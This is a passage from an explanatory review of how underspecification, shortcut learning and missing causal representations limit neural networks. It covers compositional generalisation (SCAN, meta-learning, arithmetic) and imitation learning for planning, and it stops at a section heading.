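The two runs have identical losses on all i.i.d. data. When the second feature is reversed, one classifies every example correctly and the other gets every example wrong.

### One limit without the others

Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a suspicious lesion with violet ink before surgery. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested how the ink affects a melanoma detector. The network was trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The team photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped out the markings.

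| Images | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | False alarms, out of 107 benign lesions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The network raised fewer false alarms on cropped images than on images that had never contained ink, so something other than ink around the lesions, or the closer framing, probably affected it too. Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training images may have had markings more often than benign lesions, but they did not test this.

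A shortcut can be the best prediction rule for the training distribution. Suppose doctors had marked 60% of melanomas and 10% of benign lesions in ink, regardless of how the lesions looked. A lesion that looks 30% likely to be a melanoma has odds of 3 to 7. An ink mark multiplies these odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, giving 18 to 7, or a probability of 72%. A network that ignored the ink would have a higher expected loss on new images from the same distribution. Training on more images from the same clinics would only make the estimate of this factor more precise.

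A correct causal model would not prevent this error by itself. A doctor who knows that ink doesn't cause cancer would still treat a colleague's marking as evidence of cancer. She would overestimate the risk in a clinic that marks every lesion, unless someone told her that it does.

The epidemic fit is underspecified but contains no spurious feature. Its parameters β and D correspond to real mechanisms, but the data don't determine the effects of an intervention. If people halved their contacts early on, β would halve, and the growth rate would fall from 0.3 per day to −0.35 if D = 1 but only to 0.125 if D = 20. A model can therefore have the right causal structure and still be wrong about whether a measure would stop an epidemic.

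A barometer forecast lacks causal information without being underspecified or relying on a shortcut. Suppose the air pressure is low on one day in five, storms follow 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days, and the barometer is accurate. The rule "80% if the needle is low, 5% otherwise" is the intended solution, and every well-trained copy of the model will learn it. If someone pushes the needle to "low" every morning, storms still occur at their usual rate:

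0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2.

The model would forecast 80%. No i.i.d. test would reveal this, nor would a test in another town with the same weather patterns, as long as nobody touched the instrument. If the designers had to expect tampering, relying on the needle would also be a shortcut, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the family of distributions the model must handle.

### How the limits combine

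When the training data allow several rules, the network's inductive bias can lead every run to the same wrong one. Suppose the second feature in the logistic regression is three times as large as the first. From small starting weights of (0.1, −0.1), training reaches a margin of 5 at about (0.62, 1.46), and from (−0.1, 0.1) it does so at about (0.38, 1.54). If the large feature is then reversed, the margins become −3.8 and −4.2, so both models misclassify the example.

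Identical failures therefore don't prove that the cause is structural, because here a model that ignored the large feature could have fit the training data just as well. To tell a structural failure from underspecification, an engineer can check whether ignoring the cue lowers i.i.d. accuracy. Ignoring the ink does lower it, but ignoring position in the stars and moons example doesn't, because shape also predicts the label perfectly.

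A network with a simplicity bias can learn a rule that predicts well but ignores the mechanism of interest, because how easy a feature is to learn has no fixed relation to its causal role.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a case where the shortcut is one of several equally good solutions. A network is given two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. It can read every pair that adds to 10 as an 8 and a 2 and still achieve the lowest possible loss. If someone used its readings to multiply a 7 by a 3, the answer would be 16 instead of 21.

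*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) offers a proof that shortcuts can displace causal features in language models. The proof assumes that the shortcut and the causal feature earn about the same training reward and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. It concludes that training favours representations with almost no information about the causal feature beyond what the shortcut provides. This conclusion is too strong, because a preference for the easier feature doesn't rule out a network that encodes both. For instance, the networks trained on digits and vehicles may have learned about the vehicles without using that information in their answers.

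### Attempts at a single explanation

Some researchers define shortcuts as causal errors. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes shortcut learning as causal model misspecification, in which a robot's action depends on something like the background texture even when the object's shape and position are held constant. This definition fits many cases but is too narrow, because a shortcut can use a real cause. A network meant to find tumours on scans might rely on the patient's age. Age raises the risk of most cancers, but on a ward where everyone is eighty, it can't distinguish patients who have tumours from those who don't.

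Teney and colleagues instead call underspecification a root cause of shortcut learning, distribution-shift failures and adversarial vulnerabilities, in which small changes to an input fool a model. They connect the limits of i.i.d. data to known results about causal discovery and hidden factors, where several explanations also fit the observations equally well. Their account explains shortcuts that have about the same i.i.d. risk as the intended rule, but not the ink shortcut, which has a lower risk.

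Their formal definition also has a flaw. They measure underspecification by finding the largest set of low-risk models in which every pair disagrees on nearly all out-of-distribution inputs, then taking that set's share of the model class. But the definition is for binary classifiers, and at least two of any three binary classifiers agree on each input. The set can therefore contain at most two models, which are a zero share of a continuous class.

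The experiments by Teney and colleagues do not depend on this definition. The researchers trained several models together and penalised similarity between their input gradients, which measure how each model's output responds to small changes in the input. On questions about photographs, three models gave the same answers to most training and validation examples while relying on different visual clues. This is good evidence that the data did not determine which features the models used, but it doesn't establish how many known shortcuts arose that way. The paper passed peer review and appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022.

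Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, start from causal reasoning. Their method shares its initials with empirical risk minimisation but is unrelated. They use the term "rung collapse" for answering a question from a higher layer of Pearl's causal hierarchy with reasoning from a lower one, such as using storm records to predict the effect of moving a barometer's needle. Rewarding an answer that happens to be right reinforces the faulty reasoning, and they regard this as the causal form of shortcut learning.

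Chang and Geng derive from the causal hierarchy theorem that next-token loss and rewards for correct answers can't distinguish associational from causal reasoning when both give the same output. This is true of any score that depends only on outputs. They also conclude that neither form of training provides any information about interventions, which doesn't follow. The two kinds of reasoning often give different answers, and when they do, a loss or reward based on the correct answer favours causal reasoning.

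Their results also suggest that models learn something about this difference. On 1,360 questions written so that the associational answer is wrong, GPT-5.2 showed rung collapse in only 3.7% of cases. Chang and Geng interpret these errors as confirmation that the problem is structural, but such a low error rate is weak evidence for that. On a larger set of questions, criticism that named causal flaws corrected 58.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers, compared with 52.8% for equally detailed criticism without causal vocabulary. The newer GPT-5.2 showed no benefit from specifically causal criticism. Its figures were 69.9% and 74.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

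Another of Chang and Geng's theorems covers cases like the barometer, where a hidden cause C affects both X and Y. A learner whose reward depends only on X and Y cannot tell from their correlation whether X causes Y, but a learner that also records the results of interventions on X can. In a simulation where X did not cause Y, the first learner became 99% confident that it did, while the second learner's confidence fell to 1% within about 50 episodes. This comparison mainly shows the value of interventional data. By Chang and Geng's own results, a learner that set X independently of C could discover from the outcomes alone that Y did not respond. Their paper is a preprint, and they acknowledge that their language-model tests use written questions instead of real interventions.

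In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) argues more broadly that a lack of theory holds back artificial general intelligence more than a lack of data or scale. His formal argument begins with the standard result that different causal structures can produce the same observations. He then shows that if two accounts of an intervention predict the same observations, Bayesian updating on those observations cannot distinguish between them. Both results support the case that causal information is missing, but neither establishes his claim about general intelligence.

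Thomas also argues that training can't correct some errors when the architecture is fixed, because it can only choose among the hypotheses that the architecture can express. This differs from underspecification, because expanding the set of hypotheses would help if the right one were missing, but not if several already fit the data equally well.

Thomas's second paper, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), comes closer to connecting underspecification with causal representations. It considers all the ways to rewrite a model's internal variables without changing its observable outputs. Only some of these also preserve the model's answers about interventions. For example, replacing separate variables for a shape's size and brightness with two mixtures of them, W₁ and W₂, can preserve the distribution of images but change what an intervention on one internal variable does. Training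 that checks only observable outputs does not inherently favor the separate variables over the mixtures. In this sense, missing causal representations are a form of underspecification inside the model.

Thomas also claims that ERM systematically produces fractured and entangled representations, where the parts of one concept are scattered and mixed with others. He shows that ERM permits such representations, but how often it produces them depends on the inductive bias. The paper's main theorem is separate from this claim and shows that, under certain assumptions, the energy-based models he proposes give the same answers as structural causal models. He leaves empirical demonstrations to future work. Both papers are single-author preprints.

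### What would remove each limit

The three problems have different tests and remedies, even where their causes overlap. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a direct test for shortcuts in robots that follow language instructions. The test takes two tasks that each appeared with its own visual cue throughout training, swaps the cues, and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instruction.

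In the table, varied data are data from other distributions, such as new hospitals.

| Limit | What it is | What reveals it | More i.i.d. data | More varied data | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The pipeline can return models that score equally well but behave differently elsewhere | Retraining with other seeds or settings, then stress tests | Helps only if the models differ on i.i.d. inputs | Helps if the new data distinguish the models | Helps if the models predict different effects |
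| Shortcut that improves i.i.d. accuracy | The best i.i.d. rule uses a spurious feature | Changing the cue while keeping the intended feature fixed | Doesn't help | Helps if the cue stops being useful | Helps if setting the cue at random breaks its link with the label |
| Shortcut that does not improve i.i.d. accuracy | Training favours the shortcut although the intended rule scores at least as well | Changing the cue, and checking whether a model can ignore it without losing accuracy | Can help if the cue sometimes fails in training | Helps if enough examples contradict the cue | Helps if enough examples have the cue set at random |
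| Missing causal representations | The model's internal parts do not match the world's variables and mechanisms, so it does not predict the effects of interventions | Questions about interventions absent from the training data | Doesn't help without causal assumptions or a suitable inductive bias | Can help, given assumptions about what changed | Reveal the effects tested, but may not identify the internal variables |

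## Do these limits explain weak compositional generalisation?

No training set of text or images contains every combination of its parts, so a network trained on one will encounter new combinations. Each of the three limits could explain why the network fails on them. The training data may not determine the right answer for a new combination, the network may have learned a shortcut that works only for familiar combinations, or it may lack separate internal representations of the parts to recombine.

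### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because human thought is systematic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by two properties of symbolic systems, which are that their representations consist of parts and that their operations depend on how those parts are arranged.

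Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement such a system. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) argues that a training method that reliably produced compositional networks would therefore refute them, but a single such network would not. ERM does not guarantee that training will produce a compositional network, even when the architecture can represent one.

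### The SCAN experiments

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the challenge into a test called SCAN, which pairs 20,910 commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" means LTURN WALK. They tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type of model that reads a command one word at a time, and trained each design five times in every experiment.

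| Test commands | Training commands | Accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | The other 80% | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | All commands that need up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Longer commands containing "turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, and all commands without it | 90.3% |
| Longer commands containing "jump" | "Jump" by itself, and all commands without it | 1.2% |

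The first row is an i.i.d. test, on which one design scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. The other three rows are o.o.d. tests. "Turn left" was easy because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks were trained to produce it in longer sequences, whereas JUMP occurred in training only in the answer to "jump".

In almost every case the network gave its own wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so these errors did not come from a poor method of picking outputs. The internal encodings suggest that the network failed because it had not learned that "jump" is the same kind of word as the other verbs. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the encoding of "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to that of "look", while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15.

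Nothing in the training loss required the network to translate "jump" correctly in new combinations. A network that translates "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP and one that translates it as WALK can have the same loss on every training command. They can also have the same i.i.d. score, because an i.i.d. test for this training set contains "jump" only by itself. The pipeline is therefore underspecified in D'Amour's sense. But if underspecification were the only cause, some networks could have succeeded by chance, and every design failed. The networks must also have shared an inductive bias that favoured the wrong solutions.

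Changing the architecture changes this bias. Dessì and Baroni (2019) report that a convolutional network did far better on SCAN than recurrent networks, although it had not learned systematic rules either. The training commands therefore allowed a better solution than the one recurrent networks found.

Even a network that scores highly on SCAN can have learned an odd rule. One of Lake and Baroni's networks made only 45 errors on the "turn left" test, all on longer commands in which one half was simply "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements of familiar words and confirmed Lake and Baroni's conclusion. But *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it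 was designed for. Models that did well on it did not necessarily do well on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions.

### What a ten-by-ten grid leaves open

A training set can leave a lot undecided. Suppose a bakery sells cakes in ten sizes and ten toppings, with a price for each of the 100 combinations. A customer knows the price of every size with the first topping and of every topping in the first size. These prices fill one row and one column of a 10 × 10 grid, so the customer knows 19 prices, because the row and column share a cell.

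If the price is a sum of one amount for the size and another for the topping, these 19 cells determine all 100 prices:

price(i, j) = price(i, 1) + price(1, j) − price(1, 1).

Suppose the smallest plain cake costs 5, a larger plain cake 8 and the smallest cherry cake 7. The larger cherry cake must then cost 8 + 7 − 5 = 10. Without the assumption that the amounts add, it could have any price, as could every other cake outside the 19 with known prices. If the cells held yes-or-no answers instead of prices, 2⁸¹ different grids (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) would agree with the 19 known cells.

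An i.i.d. test cannot distinguish a network that has learned to add from one that has memorised the 19 prices. The test contains only combinations from the same row and column as the training data, so both networks can score perfectly.

The arrangement of the known cells matters as well as their number:

| Known cells | Number known | Cells determined if the effects add | Cells determined without that assumption |
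|---|---|---|---|
| One row and one column | 19 | 100 | 19 |
| The diagonal only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The diagonal and the cell to the right of each diagonal cell | 19 | 100 | 19 |
| Sizes 1–5 with toppings 1–5, and sizes 6–10 with toppings 6–10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nine complete rows | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The fourth arrangement has 50 known prices but leaves the other half undetermined. Adding 2 to the amount for each large size and subtracting 2 from the amount for each of the last five toppings would change no known price, but a large cake with one of the first five toppings would cost 2 more. A larger dataset can therefore determine less than a smaller one whose combinations connect all the parts.

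### When theory guarantees composition

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, extend this reasoning from sums to many other ways of combining parts. Their example is an image with two simple shapes. One function draws each shape, and a composition function puts the two drawings together. Their theorem states that a model that matches the training images will also match all new combinations if four conditions hold:

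- Every variant of each shape occurs somewhere in training.
- The training combinations are varied enough to reveal each shape completely. If one shape covers another, for instance, each hidden pixel must be visible in some other image.
- The model uses the same composition function as the process that made the images.
- The functions are smooth, and the model draws the parts of at least one training image correctly.

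Ordinary supervised training is enough to fit the images. One study compared a plain network with a compositional one using R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

| Training combinations | Network | R² on the training distribution | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Plain | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| One row and one column | Plain | 0.948 | −0.500 |
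| One row and one column | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |

In the last two rows the i.i.d. scores are almost equal, but only one network can handle new combinations. This is good evidence that underspecification can cause a failure to compose, because structure in the architecture was enough to remove the failure. However, somebody who knows how the parts combine still has to supply that structure. That is easy for shapes on a canvas, but nobody can write down a composition function for everything people say.

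In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for classifiers. They use Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of birds against land or water, but leave waterbirds on land out of training. Because this group is never the correct label during training, a classifier trained by ERM to predict both the bird and the background learns to give it a probability of zero.

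The proof assumes that the probability of an image x, given its bird and background, has the form

p(x | bird, background) = exp(−E₁(x, bird) − E₂(x, background)) / Z,

where E₁ and E₂ are functions to be learned, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, as in the price grid. For the missing group,

log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | landbird, land) + log p(x | waterbird, water) − log p(x | landbird, water) + a constant.

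Suppose a photograph of a waterbird on land has relative probabilities of 0.4 under "landbird, land", 0.2 under "waterbird, water" and 0.02 under "landbird, water". If these three groups are equally common, a classifier limited to them gives "landbird" a probability of 0.42/0.62, or 68%. With the constant taken as zero, the formula gives the missing group, "waterbird, land", a value of 0.4 × 0.2/0.02 = 4. If all four groups are equally common, the probability of "waterbird" is then 4.2/4.62, or 91%.

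Mahajan and colleagues describe exactly which new groups this method can reach. They write each group as a list of zeros and ones, with one position for every possible bird and background:

(0,1,0,1) − (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,1,0) = (1,0,0,1).

The first two positions stand for waterbird and landbird, and the last two for water and land. The result is the missing group, a waterbird on land. The discrete affine hull is the set of all groups that one can reach by adding and subtracting training groups in this way, with weights that sum to 1. Under the assumed form, the learned probabilities are correct everywhere in the hull, and no guarantee is possible outside it. In the price grid, the hull of one row and one column contains all 100 cells, while the hull of the two separate blocks contains only the 50 known cells.

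In compositional risk minimisation, the engineer trains a classifier of this additive form by minimising the ordinary risk, then corrects its probabilities for the groups that were missing. The method therefore keeps ERM and adds an assumption about structure and an adjustment for the new mix of groups. The example also shows that failures of composition are not always cases of underspecification. This failure is structural in D'Amour's terms, because 68% is the correct probability for the training distribution, and more photographs from the same three groups would only make the estimate more precise.

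Even a suitable architecture may not be enough without compression. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three binary inputs and the rule y = (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ. The training set contains every input except 100 and 110. Suppose the network first computes a hidden value h from x₁ and x₂, then combines h with x₃. The pair 10 appears in training only with x₃ = 1, so if h has a separate value for 10, the training data don't determine the answer for 100. If h can take only two values, a network that fits the training data must give 10 and 01 the same value, because the two pairs have the same answer when x₃ = 1. The network then gives 100 the same answer as 010, which is in the training set.

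Li presents matching structure and minimal internal codes as together necessary and sufficient for provable composition. The sufficiency proof is more useful than the necessity proof, because the latter assumes that each part of such a model has already received all its test inputs during training, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

### Memorised pieces of computation

Shortcut learning can explain failures where a model has seen plenty of combinations. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines composition as carrying out a calculation with many steps. The paper tests language models on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum. It represents each solution as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results, to measure how many steps a problem needs.

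GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. Lack of task-specific training does not fully explain this decline. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included every step of the solution. Training long after in-distribution accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for the version without steps, did not improve accuracy on larger problems either.

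This result fits the definition of a shortcut; the intended solution here is ordinary long multiplication. Dziri and colleagues attribute the models' success partly to matching new problems with pieces of computation that appeared in training.

Some parts of an answer do not need the full calculation at all. In 37 × 48 = 1,776, the last digit depends only on 7 × 8 = 56. The first digit must be 1, because any two-digit number starting with 3 times any starting with 4 lies between 1,200 and 1,911. A model can therefore get both ends of the answer right without working out the middle. To find such patterns, the team measured how much a set of input digits X reveals about an output digit Y:

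relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if it reveals nothing. For the last digit of a product and the last digits of the two factors, it is 1. The models had learned the patterns that this measure predicted, with or without worked steps.

Dziri and colleagues also discuss another possible cause of failure on larger problems, which is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. A model that had learned the right method could therefore still fail on long problems. Reducing the errors per step would help such a model, but would not teach the method to a model that matches familiar pieces. Both kinds of model can lose accuracy as problems get larger, so the evidence for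 pattern matching comes mainly from which answers and partial answers the models got right.

### Does composition need separate mechanisms?

The causal account starts from the principle of independent causal mechanisms. In SCAN, "twice" repeats whatever action comes before it. A network with a separate internal part for "twice" could apply that part to "jump" as soon as it had learned the word "jump". Mahajan and colleagues similarly suggest that the function for each attribute can be thought of as an independent mechanism.

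Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, provide evidence that networks that can handle new combinations of familiar parts represent those parts internally. They trained networks on artificial tasks, each combining a few modules from a larger set, then tried to identify each task's modules from the networks' internal activity with a linear formula. The better this worked, the better the networks handled new combinations. When they gave networks a direct list of the modules, those that failed on new combinations lost this information in their deeper layers.

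The team found a weaker relationship in four image generators. They used prompts such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt, and checked whether the image contained every element. Success varied between types of prompt, and differences in how well a formula could recover the elements from a model's activity accounted for 49% to 76% of that variation.

These are correlations, so they do not show that representing the parts makes a network compose. Wiedemer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with more clearly separated representations did not generalise better to new combinations. A network also needs operations that use the parts correctly, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's second requirement.

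Compositional generalisation also does not require causal knowledge. Suppose the readings of a barometer and a humidity gauge contribute separately to a storm forecast. A model that adds the two contributions can be right about a pair of readings it has never seen, and still wrongly forecast a storm when someone pushes the barometer's needle down. The model only needs to separate the contributions in the way they are separated in the data. The causal account is therefore more useful as a reason to expect separable parts in the world than as an explanation of why a particular network failed.

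### Training a network to learn new languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a standard network. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a transformer on many small invented languages instead of one. In each language, made-up words translate into sequences of colours. In one, "fep" repeats the colour before it and "gazzer" shows it three times. The network receives some translated examples and must translate new phrases from the same language.

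Because word meanings change between languages, memorising what "fep" means does not lower the loss for long. The network does better if it infers the meanings from the examples and combines them. Each training example is now a whole language instead of a single command, but training still reduces average error on a sample. If the method works, it shows that ERM can produce compositional behaviour when the training distribution requires it.

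The network did as well as human volunteers, and sometimes better. Both outperformed ChatGPT and GPT-4 at the time, according to a university press release by James Devitt.

Woydt and colleagues dispute that the network learned to compose systematically. They compared the 200 languages in the validation set with the 100,000 used for training, ignoring the names of the words and colours, and found that 179 used a combination of grammar rules that had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have memorised these combinations and needed the examples only to attach the right words. They also ran the published network ten times on each test phrase. On its three worst languages it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst, it kept confusing "fep" with "gazzer", although several examples made the meaning of "gazzer" clear.

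The overlap is the more serious objection, because it makes the test with new languages mostly an i.i.d. test one level up, which a shortcut could pass. The three failures are weaker evidence, because Woydt and colleagues chose them as the worst of 200. Some phrases in the test were also ambiguous, so even a perfectly systematic reader would not always have known which answer the designers wanted.

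Griffiths and colleagues, including Brenden Lake, who also worked on SCAN and meta-learning for compositionality, take the opposite view. They concede that new architectures alone did not solve the problem and that perfectly systematic training data do not guarantee systematic behaviour. But they point out that large language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together, such as a proof about prime numbers in the form of a Shakespearean poem. Even with GPT-2, an early language model, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared in no training sentence. They say a gap between networks and people remains, since misspellings or a change of tone can still alter a model's behaviour, but describe it as smaller than ever before.

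The two sides partly apply different standards. Woydt and colleagues require rules that hold every time and evidence about the internal representations. Griffiths and colleagues compare networks with people, who also make mistakes with rules and let what they know about the world interfere with logic. A network that scores high on average but makes occasional errors could still count as able to compose by the human standard, but its score would not be enough to show this by the stricter one.

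It is unclear how weak compositional generalisation still is in current models. The failures on multiplication and puzzles came from the 2023 versions of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In the 2026 causal-reasoning tests by Clarke and colleagues, a tiny change of wording made GPT-5.2 fail a question, but one question is too little evidence of a general weakness.

### More combinations and larger networks

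Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiments had already hinted that networks need more combinations in their training data rather than a new training objective. When eight longer commands with "jump" were added to the training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%. It reached 77.8% with 16 added commands and 88.4% with 32. The networks did learn from these examples, although a person would not need them.

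Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary networks can compose very well if they have enough parameters and train on enough combinations. In one experiment, each task used three of 16 modules. Sufficiently large networks reached an R² of at least 0.95 on new combinations, whether the task description was a list of modules, a sentence or a few examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

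Simplicity bias may explain why. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32. A network that memorises combinations has to store far more in the second case, while one that has learned the modules has only twice as many to store. Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of units this second kind of network needs grows only linearly with the number of modules. The bias that leads a network to an easy shortcut in one dataset can therefore favour the compositional rule in another, though the team did not prove that gradient descent will find this rule.

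A robot experiment shows that the number of possible combinations matters even when the proportion used for training stays the same. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and trained on a third of the possible combinations. With 180 possible commands, they carried out 85.1% of the untrained ones successfully. With 48, this fell to 29%. The robots learned through their own exploration, so this effect is not limited to ERM on a fixed dataset.

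More examples of the same combinations are less useful. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* varied the amount of data separately from the diversity of concepts and the coverage of their combinations, and found that diversity improved composition, rather than the amount of data. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that different sets of modules can produce identical training data if some modules occur only with one another, as in the two blocks of the price grid. No network of any size is then guaranteed to generalise. Performance also fell when some modules were rare in training, but not when a few were very common.

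Sparse coverage is thus partly another name for underspecification, and these experiments support that account. But they used artificial tasks, where the researchers knew every module and could choose which combinations to include. Nobody has a list of the modules behind ordinary text or photographs. Progress can also be slow. *-CFQ* (2020), which tested how well models translate questions into database queries, found that more training data kept helping, but new combinations remained difficult at every training-set size in the study.

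### Could the networks be too shallow?

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) argues that transformers fail to generalise to new structures because they pass each token through a fixed number of layers, while more deeply nested sentences need more steps. For example, to decide whether "it is not the case that both A and either B or C" is true, one has to settle "either B or C" first.

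The argument compares TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, with NC¹, where the circuits' depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Evaluating arbitrarily nested combinations of "and", "or" and "not" is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Wei relies on another 2026 result, in which Kraus and colleagues show that a transformer can learn to handle inputs of any length only for problems in TC⁰, even if it writes out intermediate steps. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, no transformer can learn to evaluate these combinations at every depth of nesting.

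This limit would hold even for a model with perfect data and no shortcuts, so it is an alternative explanation to the three limits. But it concerns unlimited nesting, and people struggle with as few as three levels of some kinds of nesting. It also can't explain the best-known failure on SCAN, where networks that had learned "walk twice" failed on "jump twice", which needs no more computation. Depth is a more plausible cause when test problems are longer or more deeply nested than the training examples. Wei's paper, a single-author preprint, cites scores on new sentence structures of 40.6% for transformers and 70.8% for systems with built-in grammatical knowledge, but these figures come from studies published in 2022 and 2023.

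A network may also be able to carry out an algorithm that training does not find. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) wrote standard algorithms directly into the weights of graph neural networks, which proves that the networks can carry them out, and compared these networks with ones trained in the ordinary way. The trained networks learned breadth-first search, which explores many paths through a graph at once, more easily than depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying the next. This difference remained after they controlled for the length and complexity of the examples.

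They infer that training favours shallow, parallel algorithms, though they call the hypothesis preliminary. If the network fits its training data with a shallow algorithm that fails on larger graphs, this preference is the kind of inductive bias that produces shortcuts. If the network can't fit its training data, the optimiser has failed to minimise the risk, and neither underspecification nor shortcut learning is the cause.

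## Do these limits explain weak planning?

Planning depends on predicting what each possible action would lead to. A driver who has to cross a river, for example, compares how long the trip would take by bridge and by tunnel. These are predictions about interventions, because she chooses the route herself, and records of past trips may not be enough to make them. If most people use the bridge at night, when it is empty, the average recorded crossing is shorter than hers would be at rush hour. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) likewise describes acting as intervening on the world, and argues that systems that learn purely from observation struggle to distinguish correlation from causation.

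A system can also produce good plans without predicting anything. A commuter takes the same road every morning out of habit, and a network that has seen enough solved problems may similarly imitate the solutions. The commuter's habit gives the same route as planning would until the road is closed. The theorems by Richens and colleagues imply that an agent without accurate information about the effects of its actions must fail at some goals with many steps, but they don't establish whether ERM can supply that information.

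### Learning to drive from recordings

The simplest way to train an agent by ERM is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. A network learns to drive from video that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

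Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of the video frames, in stretches that average ten frames. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, or 2% of all frames, so it scores 98% on held-out video. On the road, the car never brakes, because the light is off when it sets out and only the network's braking can turn it on.

The light is a spurious feature, and relying on it is a shortcut. A pneumonia detector's shortcut fails when the model is used in a new hospital. The driving network's shortcut can fail on the same streets, because the shift occurs as soon as the network's actions replace the driver's. De Haan and colleagues express the missing knowledge as p(A | do(X)), where A is the expert's action and X is the observation. For example, switching the light on by hand would not make a driver brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under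 Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the example as a case of a hidden common cause, in which a hazard makes the expert brake and the braking turns on the light.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added information about the previous action to standard control tasks. In the video game Pong, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. A network given the number predicted held-out expert moves better than one without it, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network given the car's past positions predicted the expert better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the ranges of the collision figures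 overlap, and a history of positions could hurt for other reasons. The Pong result is more convincing because the two networks' inputs differed only in the added number.

Their remedy relies on interventions. They train one network that can act on any subset of the input variables, try different subsets in the environment, and keep the one that earns the most reward. On two control tasks, a few dozen attempts were enough to find the true causes of the expert's actions. The method needs inputs in which each variable stands for one thing. When the researchers mixed the variables of one task together, the method earned less reward with the same number of attempts. So this failure involves both a shortcut and missing causal information, which recordings of the expert could not have provided without further assumptions.

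### Good routes from a bad map

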